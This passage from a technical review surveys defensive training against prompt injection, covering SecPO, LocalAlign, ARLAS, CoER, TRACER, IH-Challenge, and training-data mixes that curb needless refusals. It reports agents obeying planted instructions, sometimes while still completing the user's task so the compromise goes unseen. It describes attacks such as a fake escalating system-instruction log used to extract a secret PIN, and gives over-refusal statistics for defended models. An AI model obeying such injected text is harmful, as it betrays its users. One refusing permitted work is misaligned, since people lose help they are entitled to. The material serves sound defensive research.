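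$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x_{\text{inj}},y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{\text{inj}})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x_{\text{inj}})\big),$$

where $r$ is a reward for secure replies and KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The KL term is there to preserve the model's general ability. But it compares the two models on inputs that contain an injection, and on those inputs the undefended model usually obeys the attacker. The loss therefore pulls the model back towards the behaviour that the training should remove.

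The ideal reference would be a model $\pi^*$ that meets two conditions. It responds to an injected input exactly as it would if the injection were absent, and it responds to clean inputs exactly as the undefended model does:

$$\pi^*(\cdot\mid x_{\text{inj}}) = \pi^*(\cdot\mid x_{\text{clean}}), \qquad \pi^*(\cdot\mid x_{\text{clean}}) = \pi_0(\cdot\mid x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Together these give $\pi^*(\cdot\mid x_{\text{inj}}) = \pi_0(\cdot\mid x_{\text{clean}})$. Nobody has such a model, but the developer made each injected input from a clean one and still has both the clean input and the undefended model. So the ideal reference's probabilities are available for every training example. Substituting them into the DPO loss gives

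$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SecPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d_\theta(x_{\text{inj}}) - d_0(x_{\text{clean}})\,]\big).$$

In code, the only change is to give the reference model the clean input.

The expression inside $\sigma$, called the margin, is $\beta$ times the difference between the current model's lead and the reference's lead. If the injection reduces the undefended model's lead by $\Delta$ and the DPO margin is $m$, the SecPO margin is $m-\beta\Delta$.

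Both losses push the model in the same direction on any single example, but with different force. The force is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, so SecPO multiplies DPO's push by

$$\frac{1+e^{m}}{1+e^{m-\beta\Delta}}.$$

In a made-up example with $\beta = 0.1$, the undefended model gives the summary a lead of 40 on the clean email and −10 on the injected email, so $\Delta = 50$. (Leads this large are normal, because the log-probability of a reply adds up over all its words.) Training has since raised the lead on the injected email to 10. The DPO margin is $0.1 \times (10+10) = 2$, which gives a push of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The SecPO margin is $0.1 \times (10-40) = -3$, which gives a push of 0.95. SecPO's push is larger by a factor of $(1+e^2)/(1+e^{-3})$, or about 8. DPO now has little effect on this example, while SecPO still pushes strongly because the model is far from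 its behaviour on the clean email.

If the injection had no effect on the undefended model, $\Delta$ is zero and the factor is 1. At the start of training $m$ is zero, so the factor can't exceed 2. It becomes large only after DPO's own push has begun to weaken. Raising DPO's learning rate would not have the same effect because it would scale every example equally.

The claim that DPO "anchors" the model needs qualification, because the equivalence with the KL objective assumes that preferences vary at random in a particular way. Here the summary is always the preferred reply, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their pairs may not satisfy the assumption. With fixed labels, increasing the margin always lowers either loss, so neither reference sets a hard limit on the margin. The reference does control how soon an example stops having much effect on training. In matched runs on Llama,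 DPO reduced the average log-probability of the bad replies to about −400 and SecPO to about −700. At either value, the model would practically never produce those exact replies, so the case for SecPO depends on the attack results.

### What SecPO achieved

Chen and colleagues trained on 19,157 pairs made from ordinary instruction-following examples. Their main tests used SEP, which contains small requests hidden in the data. SEP uses telltale words to detect when a model has followed an injection, but these can produce false matches, such as "cat" inside "indicate". They therefore also required nine judgments from three language models to agree that the model had followed the injection. The adaptive tests used 1,024 items and three attack methods not used in training: a genetic search in the style of *The Attacker Moves Second*, TAP, and PISmith.

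In the table, the searches have up to 800 attempts per item and PISmith has ten. An attack counts as successful if any attempt works. Utility is the average score without attacks on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

| Model and training | Static attacks (%) | Genetic search (%) | TAP (%) | PISmith (%) | Utility (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | 98.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 46.9 |
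| Meta-SecAlign | 1.8 | 89.1 | 84.6 | 95.1 | 47.3 |
| DPO with searched attacks | 2.3 | 29.2 | 31.9 | 23.5 | 47.1 |
| SecPO with searched attacks | 1.4 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 7.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 98.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 88.9 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2.9 | 93.7 | 90.1 | 94.0 | 88.4 |
| DPO with searched attacks | 5.5 | 60.9 | 46.5 | 6.5 | 88.5 |
| SecPO with searched attacks | 1.8 | 13.3 | 12.5 | 1.8 | 89.1 |

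DPO with searched attacks is far more secure than Meta-SecAlign against every adaptive attack, but it scores slightly worse against static attacks on both models. A developer who looked only at static attacks would therefore have rejected it. Changing the loss as well cuts the adaptive attacks' success rates by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. The comparison adds the new loss only after the searched attacks, so it doesn't show how much the loss would achieve alone against these attackers. In a test on Llama where the attacker had access to the model's internals, the new loss lowered one attack's success rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but another's rose from 9.7% to 10.6%.

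Only the Llama run included the search. Chen and colleagues stored the attacks it found and reused them to train Qwen3.6-27B, which took 7 hours on 8 processors. With DPO, the stored attacks seem to have been less useful for training Qwen, since the genetic search still succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 29.2% on Llama. With SecPO, the success rates on the two models were almost equal. The stored attacks also improved another training method, based on distillation, reducing the success rate of the genetic search from 86.7% to 34.4%. Chen and colleagues have released the attacks, so other groups can skip the search, the step that takes the most computation.

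#### Agent tasks

The training examples involved no tools, but the defence carried over to agents that use them. On 80 AgentDojo cases with up to 800 attempts each, the genetic search succeeded in 81.3% against the undefended Qwen model, 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against SecPO (seven cases, 95% confidence interval 3.6% to 17.2%). It succeeded in 11.3% against GPT-5.5, or nine cases, which is too close to SecPO's result to rank the two. Chen and colleagues ran AgentDojo with its option of repeating the user's request, itself a simple defence, so the results don't come from training alone.

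DTaP is a larger benchmark of agent tasks in areas such as medicine, finance and customer service, with strong attacks fixed in advance. On 1,838 of its cases, attack success was 50.8% for the undefended model, 45.9% for Meta-SecAlign and 7.6% for SecPO. Utility under attack rose from 65.8% to 74.5%. SecPO also resisted instructions written on images. An adaptive attack with up to 1,600 attempts never succeeded against it in three tests, but succeeded at least 77% of the time against Meta-SecAlign.

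SecPO and Meta-SecAlign train models to ignore everything in the untrusted slot, but AgentDyn's tasks depend on helpful third-party instructions. SecPO still completed 43 of the 60 tasks, the same number as the undefended model. Meta-SecAlign completed 46, but a difference of three tasks is too small to mean much. These results are good evidence, though from a small sample, that the training doesn't make models reject every third-party instruction. Claude Opus 5.0, a much stronger model in general, completed 42, and when Chen and colleagues inspected its runs, they found that excessive refusals accounted for much of the shortfall.

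Attacks also became more expensive. On AgentDojo, a successful attack cost an average of $0.88 against the undefended Qwen model, $5.92 against Meta-SecAlign and $34.90 against SecPO. The increase would discourage someone sending injections to thousands of strangers, but it would hardly deter someone trying to steal from a company's bank account.

#### Knowing which text to distrust

SecPO assumes someone has already told the agent which text is untrusted. In the tests, Chen and colleagues put everything an attacker could have altered into the untrusted slot. They argue the right label is clear in most real cases, and give an email from someone the user knows as an example of trusted text. But an acquaintance's account can be hacked, and a trusted colleague may forward a message from a stranger. The label also doesn't settle how to treat a project's AGENTS file, which the agent should sometimes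 obey. Chen and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of the problem and call handling them reliably an open direction.

The attacks that still succeed exploit this gap. Among the 140 successful attacks on DTaP, the injection often presented an unauthorized action as a necessary step in the user's own task. In one case, the user wanted a software environment repaired, a README file in the project listed an unrelated programming task as a requirement, and the agent did both. In 75 of the 140 cases, the agent also completed the user's task, so a user who checked only the result would have seen nothing wrong. Both models ran without extended reasoning in these experiments, so the effect on reasoning models needs separate tests.

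### Wrong answers that are nearly right

Chen and colleagues looked for more persuasive wording, but their injected requests still came from unrelated tasks. Gong and colleagues inject questions related to the user's task. In their example, a user asks whether a forecast indicates a particular kind of weather, and the correct answer is "True". A pair in the style of Meta-SecAlign might insert a multiplication problem with the answer 98. The model can learn to reject 98 because it looks nothing like an answer to the user's question. Gong and colleagues instead insert a question about rain in the same forecast, whose answer is "False". To reject that answer, the model has to distinguish the user's question from the injected one.

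Their method, LocalAlign, begins with Meta-SecAlign training. A language model then writes a nearby request for each example in a single step, which avoids the long search. The third stage resembles DPO, but gives each example its own value of $\beta$:

$$\beta_i = \beta_0\,e^{\lambda \tanh(z_i)}, \qquad z_i = \frac{\mu - d_i}{s}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the correct reply's lead over the wrong one, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the leads in the current batch. Examples with a small lead get a larger $\beta_i$. The tanh function keeps extreme examples from dominating. Without it, attacks on Qasper, a test with questions about long documents, succeeded 27% of the time instead of 7%.

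LocalAlign and SecPO both concentrate on difficult examples. LocalAlign measures difficulty by the current model's uncertainty between the two replies, while SecPO measures it by how far the injection shifted the original model.

On Llama 3.1 8B, fixed attacks against LocalAlign succeeded 7% of the time on Qasper and never on InjecAgent, compared with 45% and 13.5% against Meta-SecAlign. A variant that imitates the markers around untrusted text still succeeded 23% of the time on HotpotQA's multi-page questions, down from 55%. These percentages aren't comparable with SecPO's, which come from a much stronger attack, a search with up to 800 attempts. On 481 DTaP cases where the injection was close to the user's task, attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time against SecPO and 55.1% against Meta-SecAlign, although SecPO's training had not specifically used such injections.

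LocalAlign's results are less favourable on utility. Gong and colleagues report that it never scores more than 2 percentage points below Meta-SecAlign, but Meta-SecAlign had already lost some ability in their tests. Compared with the original models, Llama fell from 80.3% to 73.9% on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, and Qwen3-4B fell from 56.7% to 49.4% on MMLU-Pro. Most of each loss occurred during the Meta-SecAlign stage. One would expect repeatedly training a model to disregard instructions to weaken its instruction-following, but the experiment doesn't establish that this caused the drop.

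### Training the attacker and the defender together

SecPO's attacker revises its injections, but the attacker model itself is not trained. ARLAS, introduced in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), trains the attacker and the agent together. The attacker adds text to a web page at each step while the agent tries to complete a task there. If the agent leaks the user's private information, the attacker gains a point and the agent loses one. If the agent completes the task, it gains a point and the attacker loses one. Both lose a point if the task fails, so the agent gains nothing by giving up.

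When an agent and its attacker are trained together, the agent can forget how to resist old tricks as it learns to resist new ones. Wang and colleagues therefore train the agent against all earlier versions of the attacker. With Gemma 3 12B, attacks on unseen web tasks made the agent leak data 12% of the time on average, down from 19%. The strongest attacker still succeeded 34% of the time, down from 55%. Without attacks, the agent completed 56% of tasks, up from 38%, largely because it had also learned from a bigger model's successful runs.

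They compared ARLAS with automated red-teaming, in which a fixed attacker model refines its injections and only the agent learns. They based this comparison partly on Google DeepMind's 2025 report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. Average attack success was 15% with their version of automated red-teaming, three points higher than with ARLAS, in which the attacker also learns. On AgentDojo, which neither method had trained on, attack success was 6.3% for the original model, 6.5% after automated red-teaming and 5.4% after ARLAS. We can infer little from these small differences about how well Google's own training worked on Gemini. With Qwen3 14B, the final attacker succeeded 17% of the time against the final ARLAS agent, compared with 12% against the original model.

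*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) obtained much larger gains by adding a stage after the contest. Its attacker can inject instructions several times during one task, revising each attempt after seeing the agent's response. The agent earns 1 point for completing the task safely, loses 0.2 if it stays safe but fails the task, and loses 1 if the attack succeeds. These rewards determine how cautious the agent should be. If an agent that continues will either finish safely or be compromised, continuing earns more on average than giving up as long as the chance of compromise is below 60%.

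After joint training, the retained attackers challenge two stronger models. Zhang and colleagues keep only the runs in which the stronger model resisted and also finished the task, and fine-tune the agent on 5,760 demonstrations, including some runs in which no injection appeared. With Qwen3.5-9B as the agent, the results on 1,187 adaptive cases were:

| Stage of CoER | Attack success (%) | Tasks completed safely (%) |
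|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.3 | 39.6 |
| After joint training | 25.8 | 54.8 |
| After learning from demonstrations | 0.2 | 76.2 |

Reinforcement learning against fixed templates had already cut attack success to 31.0%, so the contest lowered it by only about five more percentage points. Most of the improvement came from the demonstrations, which show the agent a complete safe route through a task. A reward at the end indicates only whether something went right or wrong. Benign utility rose slightly, from 77.9% to 80.5%, so the agent did not become safer by giving up on tasks.

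The 0.2% figure is less conclusive than it looks because the main test used one attacker with frozen weights against every system, and the tasks came from the same seven domains as the training. Given PISmith's success against Meta-SecAlign, the more demanding test is to train a new attacker specifically against the finished agent. OpenAI has also trained on generated attacks at a larger scale, with GPT-Red and the IH-Challenge dataset, but Chen and colleagues note that the full recipes remain proprietary.

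### The same attack through another channel

All these methods vary the content of the attack. In *TRACER*, Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026) held the content fixed and varied how it reached the model. They gave small Qwen2.5 models school mathematics problems, let them answer, and then presented misleading text as a follow-up message, a retrieved document, a tool result or a message from another agent. They counted an attack as successful if the model changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

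Across six versions of a 3-billion-parameter model trained to resist attacks in follow-up messages, those attacks succeeded 18% of the time. The same text succeeded 53% of the time when presented as a retrieved document. The models had learned to resist follow-up messages rather than the misleading content. Documents may have worked better because they seem more authoritative, but their formatting and position also differed, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

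TRACER trains a model on attacks delivered through the channels the finished system will use. It rewards the model for keeping a correct answer when the new text is invalid, and for correcting a wrong answer when the text is valid. A further term keeps the model's reasoning after an attack close to its earlier correct reasoning. Training on retrieved documents cut attack success in that channel from 65.5% to 6.1%. Rewarding only the final answer cut it to 21.3%, so the composite reward and the reasoning term both contributed. The document-trained model still gave way to about 26% of attacks through tools and other agents, and to 23.8% of attacks written with the defence in mind. Training on both documents and tool results lowered average attack success across all four channels to 13.9%.

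Mishra and colleagues measure both kinds of overtrust. Some of their attacks are orders for the model to abandon its reasoning, and others are wrong answers presented as already verified. Document training reduced the success rate of the orders from 77.5% to 2.3%, and of the false answers from 54.5% to 3.4%. So training against attacks can also reduce misplaced trust in evidence, at least on problems that the model can solve without help.

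That last condition makes it hard to tell whether the model has become selective. Mishra and colleagues tested this by placing valid evidence beside an injection, and the model answered 81–83% of the problems correctly. But it could already solve 78–82% with no outside text, so a model that had learned to ignore every document would have scored about the same.

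## Choosing training data that does not teach needless refusal

The attacks in a training set usually resemble one another in ways unrelated to their purpose. If every planted instruction comes at the end of the input, the model could learn to ignore instructions that its user didn't give, or it could learn to ignore whatever comes last. Both rules produce the right reply to every training example, so the model could learn either one. The difference appears only when a user puts a legitimate request at the end, which a model that learned the second rule would ignore.

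The obvious remedy is to add examples where the two rules call for different responses, such as a harmless request in the place where attacks usually appear. The developer must then decide what these examples look like and how many to include.

### Shortcuts based on position, wording and topic

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, describe the danger in terms of mutual information, $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Let $\phi(x)$ be a surface feature of an input $x$, such as the position of an instruction, and let $z$ be its label, "attack" or "harmless". They expect a model to learn the shortcut when, in the training data,

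$$I(\phi(x);z) \gg I(\text{intent}(x);z).$$

If the labels are correct, intent determines them, so no surface feature can predict them better than intent does. But a feature that predicts them almost as well, and is far easier to detect, would cause the same trouble as one that predicted them better.

The researchers tested released Llama 3 and Mistral models before and after defensive training with StruQ or SecAlign. All the test inputs were harmless, so every refusal was a mistake. To test for a position shortcut, they put two unrelated multiple-choice questions into one prompt and asked for answers to both. The questions came from GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. They counted a refusal whenever they couldn't find an answer in the reply, so silently skipping a question also counted.

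| Model | GPQA, first question refused (%) | GPQA, second question refused (%) | MMLU, first question refused (%) | MMLU, second question refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, undefended | 0.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 14.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 4.0 | 50.0 | 3.5 | 34.0 |
| Mistral, undefended | 24.0 | 16.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Mistral with StruQ | 14.0 | 34.0 | 2.4 | 62.2 |
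| Mistral with SecAlign | 6.0 | 74.0 | 1.1 | 89.6 |

The Llama results are not good evidence of a position shortcut. In those prompts, the first question was in the user's message and the second was in the slot for untrusted data. StruQ and SecAlign train a model to ignore instructions in that slot, so the defended models were doing roughly what they were trained to do. Ignoring the second question was still a mistake, because the system message included an instruction to answer both.

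The Mistral prompts put both questions in a single block of instructions, with nothing to mark the second as untrusted. The SecAlign version still skipped 89.6% of the second MMLU questions and only 1.1% of the first, which is strong evidence that it had learned to treat whatever came later as untrusted. The comparison with the undefended model is less certain, because the study's appendix suggests that the undefended models answered each question in a separate prompt. But in another test, with five questions per prompt, undefended Mistral kept answering throughout, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question on. The study did not test Meta-SecAlign, the later version trained with injections at random positions.

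The evidence for a wording shortcut is weaker. Li and colleagues gave each model 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks and asked whether they were prompt injections. Llama wrongly flagged 8 of them before defensive training, 14 after StruQ and 18 after SecAlign. Mistral flagged 3, 17 and 0 respectively. The test also measured only how the models classified the prompts, not how they behave when given them as tasks.

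The study's headline figure, an increase of up to 50% in false refusals, comes from separate filters, not the retrained models. ProtectAI's filter flagged 13.8% of ordinary harmless prompts and 53.9% of harmless prompts with suspicious words, while LakeraGuard flagged 9.1% and 58.5%. These rates come from two different sets of prompts. When Li and colleagues removed only the suspicious words from the second set, ProtectAI's rate fell to 23.8%, but LakeraGuard's fell only to 47.7%, so most of LakeraGuard's false alarms had some other cause.

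To test for a topic shortcut, they measured average accuracy on GPQA, MMLU and a set of competition mathematics problems. They report that it fell from 31.6% to 12.8% for Llama with StruQ training, and from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral with SecAlign training. They attribute the losses to the defensive training not having covered these subjects. But three of the four averages for defended models are within 0.1 points of those from the two-question test, so the losses probably include all the skipped second questions. They also did not compare the results with those on familiar subjects. A topic shortcut is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for one.

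### Conflicts with harmless twins

Li and colleagues suggest training on harmless examples that resemble attacks. OpenAI included such examples in IH-Challenge, a dataset it released in March 2026 for teaching the instruction hierarchy through reinforcement learning. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (*IH-Challenge*, 2026) designed the dataset so that a model could earn a high reward only by handling conflicts between instructions correctly.

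Each task has a higher-ranked instruction that is easy to follow, such as including the word "kiwi" or replying in valid JSON, a standard data format. If the tasks were difficult, a model might fail one for lack of ability, and the training would punish it as if it had obeyed the wrong source. The tasks also have to stay easy during an attack, or the attacker could make the model fail by turning a simple counting task into one with thousands of words.

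A short Python program grades each reply. Guo and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because the model in training can exploit a judge's mistakes. In one of their examples, the system message asks for a sentiment label in lower case, and a lower-ranked message asks for a capital letter. The model correctly answers "positive", but the judge scores this as a successful attack. The program checks only whether the reply satisfies the higher-ranked instruction, so it works whatever the attacker writes.

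The lower-ranked message is blank until training begins. An attacker model without safety guardrails then searches for a message to fill it, much as SecPO's attacker does, except that the grading program grades each attempt. The attacker's last message completes the training example. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks become harder because they have to work against a model that keeps improving.

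#### The PIN task

In one kind of conflict task, the system message gives the model a secret four-digit PIN and forbids it to reveal the number. An attacker then writes a user message to try to extract the PIN. In one attack from the paper, the attacker imitates a log of new system instructions, each with a higher priority number than the last, and demands a summary that includes the original system message. The model passes if its reply doesn't contain the PIN, so it could pass every such task by refusing whenever a PIN comes up.

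The harmless twin has the same system message, but the user wants a dummy four-digit PIN for testing. The rule doesn't forbid this, so the model should supply a number other than the real PIN, perhaps 8305. The attacker rewrites the request to look forbidden without changing its meaning. To discourage changes in meaning, the attacker's instructions describe two models that will receive the new wording. A safe model should be fooled into refusing, but an unsafe model that does whatever it's told should still answer correctly. If the attacker turned the request into a demand for the real PIN, the unsafe model would answer incorrectly by revealing it.

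Refusing the twin counts as a failure, so a model that always refuses passes only the conflict task, and a model that always obeys passes only the twin. To pass both, a model has to work out whether the request actually breaks the rule.

A developer can also make a twin by changing the rule instead of the request. In some of the dataset's harmless cases, the system message gives the model a password and says the password isn't confidential.

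### What IH-Challenge achieved

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, an ordinary released model, on the dataset and a small set of general tasks, and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. This training raised the model's average robustness on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Gandalf passwords, system against user | 0.99 | 0.99 |
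| Gandalf passwords, developer against user | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| TensorTrust, system against user | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| TensorTrust, developer against user | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| RealGuardrails, distractors | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| RealGuardrails, handwritten | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| System IFEval | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Tutor hiding an answer, system against user | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Tutor hiding an answer, developer against user | 0.97 | 0.99 |
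| Conversations with system–user conflicts | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Conversations with system–developer conflicts | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Conversations with developer–user conflicts | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Harmless requests, IH-Challenge | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Harmless requests, TensorTrust | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
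| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The perfect score on OpenAI's injection test shows that training on simple rules can carry over to agents reading tool output, although the attacks in that test were static. The perfect score on harmless IH-Challenge requests is weaker evidence about needless refusal, because those requests closely resemble the training examples. TensorTrust, a set of attacks and defences from an online game, is a better check, and the score on it hardly changed.

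The chat win rate fell by five points and the preference score by six, although OpenAI lists the last six rows, including these two, under the heading "No capability regressions". These are the two tests closest to ordinary conversation. The losses are small next to the gains in robustness, but users would encounter them far more often than attacks.

The training also made the model better at following a written safety policy. With such a policy in the system message, its unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and it stayed about as helpful. But none of the published tests of harmless requests involves a tool result that the agent needs to act on, so an agent that stops to ask for a verification code it could have looked up might pass them all.

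#### Training without the harmless twins

Guo and colleagues repeated the training with some kinds of task left out, to find out what each kind contributed. In this table, a higher overrefusal score means fewer needless refusals.

| Tasks used in training | Robustness | Overrefusal score | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.773 |
| No harmless twins | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.974 | 0.613 |
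| No harmless twins and no single-rule tasks | 0.924 | 0.899 | 0.957 | 0.751 |

Without the twins, the model became slightly more robust and slightly safer, so a developer who measured only those two things would have left them out. But failures on harmless requests more than tripled, from 5.0% to 16.9%, and helpfulness fell by 16 points. The formula for when extra caution pays shows how poor this exchange is. The model gains 1.6 points of robustness and loses 11.9 points on harmless requests. If 1% of requests were attacks, leaving out the twins would be worthwhile only if obeying an attack did about 740 times as much harm as a needless refusal. (These tests are much harder than ordinary traffic, so this is only a rough guide.)

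#### People and trained attackers

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts. For most combinations of a model and a type of task, those who succeeded shared a $510 bonus, which gave participants a reason to work on the hardest combinations and keep their methods secret.

| System attacked | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken (%) | Success per attempt (%) |
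|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 32.84 | 36.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 265 | 52.39 | 11.7 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with output monitor | 268 | 43.08 | 7.1 | 0.2 |

The attackers broke a third as many tasks with the trained model, even though they tried harder. The output monitor is a second copy of the same model that checks each reply for violations. Other safeguards were less useful after the training. For example, repeating the higher-ranked instruction at the end of the prompt helped GPT-5-Mini with little loss in capability. With GPT-5-Mini-R, safeguards of this kind brought small gains but larger losses in capability, and some also reduced robustness.

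Finally, they reversed the reward and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a frozen copy of GPT-5-Mini-R. The attacker's success rate started low and rose throughout training. The monitor slowed the attacker but didn't stop it. Like Meta-SecAlign, GPT-5-Mini-R is therefore much less secure against an attacker who can practise on it than against attacks fixed in advance.

### Tasks that refusal cannot win

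Surprisingly, the model refused fewer harmless requests when it trained on neither twins nor single-rule tasks (the last row of the ablation table) than when it trained on single-rule tasks without twins. This is likely because many single-rule tasks, including the PIN task, reward refusal, while other tasks in the dataset do not. In one of those, the model must find the latest city named in a message and reply with a line such as "city=Rome", so refusing earns nothing. Guo and colleagues don't test this explanation, and the runs also differed in how varied their data was.

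A later dataset has only tasks of this kind. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) distinguish goals (what to do) from constraints (how to do it). They found no conflicts between two goals in IH-Challenge or in HieraSuite, a similar dataset from NVIDIA, so they wrote pairs of text-processing instructions in which each instruction applies to the text of the other. For example, the system message is an instruction to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user asks the model to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The model should wrap the user's message in tags without following it. A program computes the right and wrong replies, and DPO trains the model to prefer the right ones.

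Chen and colleagues measured conflict resistance, a model's score on a task with a conflict divided by its score on the same task without one. Training on 9,544 of these pairs raised conflict resistance by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B, averaged over four benchmarks of more realistic tasks. In one test, a README file included an instruction for the agent to run an installation command. The original Qwen model tried to run it, but the trained model summarized the project and asked first.

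The training data contained no harmless versions of the conflict examples, yet average performance on eight conflict-free tests changed by only +1.7 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Gemma. This fits the idea that models learn to refuse from tasks that reward refusal. In a few cases, though, conflict resistance exceeded 100%, meaning the model did worse without a conflict. Chen and colleagues interpret this as excessive caution and conclude that training also needs conflict-free examples. They did not test adaptive attacks.

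### How closely the harmless examples should match

The clearest evidence on matching comes from training models to refuse dangerous requests, which is related to training them to resist hidden instructions. A model that learns to refuse a request about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents may also associate filing cabinets with refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of each such request and keep everything else. The filing cabinet request became a question about how to open the cabinet legally and retrieve the documents.

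Unusually, their main experiments began with models whose makers had deliberately removed most refusals, including a version of Llama 3 8B. They trained the Llama model to refuse harmful requests and added either about 22,000 general-purpose examples or only 248 matched ones to the training data. The table gives averages over five tests of harmless requests and three of harmful ones.

| Training of Llama 3 | Harmless requests refused (%) | Harmful requests answered (%) |
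|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 83.4 |
| Supervised, general examples | 89.6 | 0.5 |
| Supervised, matched examples | 28.5 | 4.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, general examples | 34.9 | 2.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, matched examples | 16.2 | 13.3 |

After supervised training with the general examples, the model refused 96% of school mathematics problems, compared with 1% after training with the matched ones. The 248 matched examples were far more useful than 22,000 others, but the model also answered harmful requests more often, especially after reinforcement learning, and still refused harmless ones more than twice as often as before.

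Xue and colleagues also reworded the harmless examples to keep fewer details of the harmful originals. Refusals of everyday questions then rose from 21% to 60%, while the share of harmful requests answered on one test fell from 8.0% to 4.2%. They counted refusals by looking for typical refusal phrases, so they would have missed replies that avoided a task without refusing it.

Training data can reduce needless refusals with only a small loss of correct ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports on models trained to refuse certain political requests. Pairing those requests with verified harmless counterparts in the training data cut needless refusals of borderline requests by 48 percentage points for a Qwen model and 53 for another model, R1. Correct refusals fell by only 3 and 4 points. Scores on XSTest, whose safe questions merely sound dangerous, barely changed, so the effect seems to be limited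 to requests like those in the pairs.

Training on harmless examples may not prevent false alarms on other kinds of harmless prompts, which is a problem for a developer who can't foresee what users will send. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained small classifiers to detect prompt injections and added harmless examples that resembled attacks. False alarms almost disappeared on similar examples they had curated, but remained common on security-related prompts from public collections. Adding more examples of the same kind did not help. For the best type of detector, no alarm threshold brought the average false alarm rate on the public prompts below about 23%, far above the target of 10%. The detectors may have learned another surface shortcut, recognizing what a curated harmless example looks like. Shire and Kim did not test whether training on prompts from the public collections would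 solve the problem, and a language model might generalize better than a small classifier.

The replies also need to be chosen carefully. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an easy way to produce them for harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. The model in training answers each prompt four times, and the researchers keep one answer that isn't a refusal. An 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, and 91% of the prompts yielded at least one usable answer. If refusals had occurred at random, only about 0.1% of the prompts would have yielded none, rather than 9%. The model must therefore have refused some prompts nearly every time. The method discards those prompts, although they are where the model most needs correction. A developer could have another model answer them.

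### What proportions work

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi and others, 2023) found that making about 5% of the training examples refusals was often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts, according to the summary in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026). Those prompts were openly toxic, so the 5% figure is a poor guide to how much training a model needs against attackers who disguise their intent.

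More recent training sets contain far more examples of caution. *Know Thy Enemy* (2026) describes a dataset of 74,810 examples for resisting prompt injection, in which most clean conversations appear again with an attack added. About 43% of the examples are clean. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) compared 15 combinations of safety examples and examples that discourage overrefusal, and found the best balance with 1,200 of each. Equal numbers are a reasonable starting point, although that comparison covered unsafe requests rather than hidden instructions.

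One controlled experiment tested how many general-purpose examples to include alongside refusals. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, trained a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. In an early version, they added many more refusals but kept the general examples at 200. The general examples' share of the data fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and the model refused half of the harmless test prompts. Increasing the general examples to 1,700 restored their share and cut refusals of harmless prompts to 23.5%. Increasing the examples of helpful answers to sensitive but harmless requests from 145 to 280 cut them to 11.8%.

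Menezes and colleagues then held the refusals and helpful answers fixed and varied the general share from 10% to 60%. Needless refusals fell from 32.4% to 5.9% as the share rose to 50%, then increased to 11.8% at 60%. The model refused every harmful test prompt at shares up to 30% and slightly fewer at higher shares. They recommend 40%, where the model wrongly refused 8.8% of harmless prompts.

The fall from 32.4% is large, but the exact optimum is uncertain. The tests had only 34 harmless and 16 harmful prompts, so the rise at 60% amounts to two more refusals. Menezes and colleagues ran each mix once and acknowledge that the differences near the optimum could be noise. Adding general examples also made the training set larger. It was more than twice as large at 60% as at 10%, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the proportion from that of extra training. A more careful test would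 keep the size of the training set fixed.

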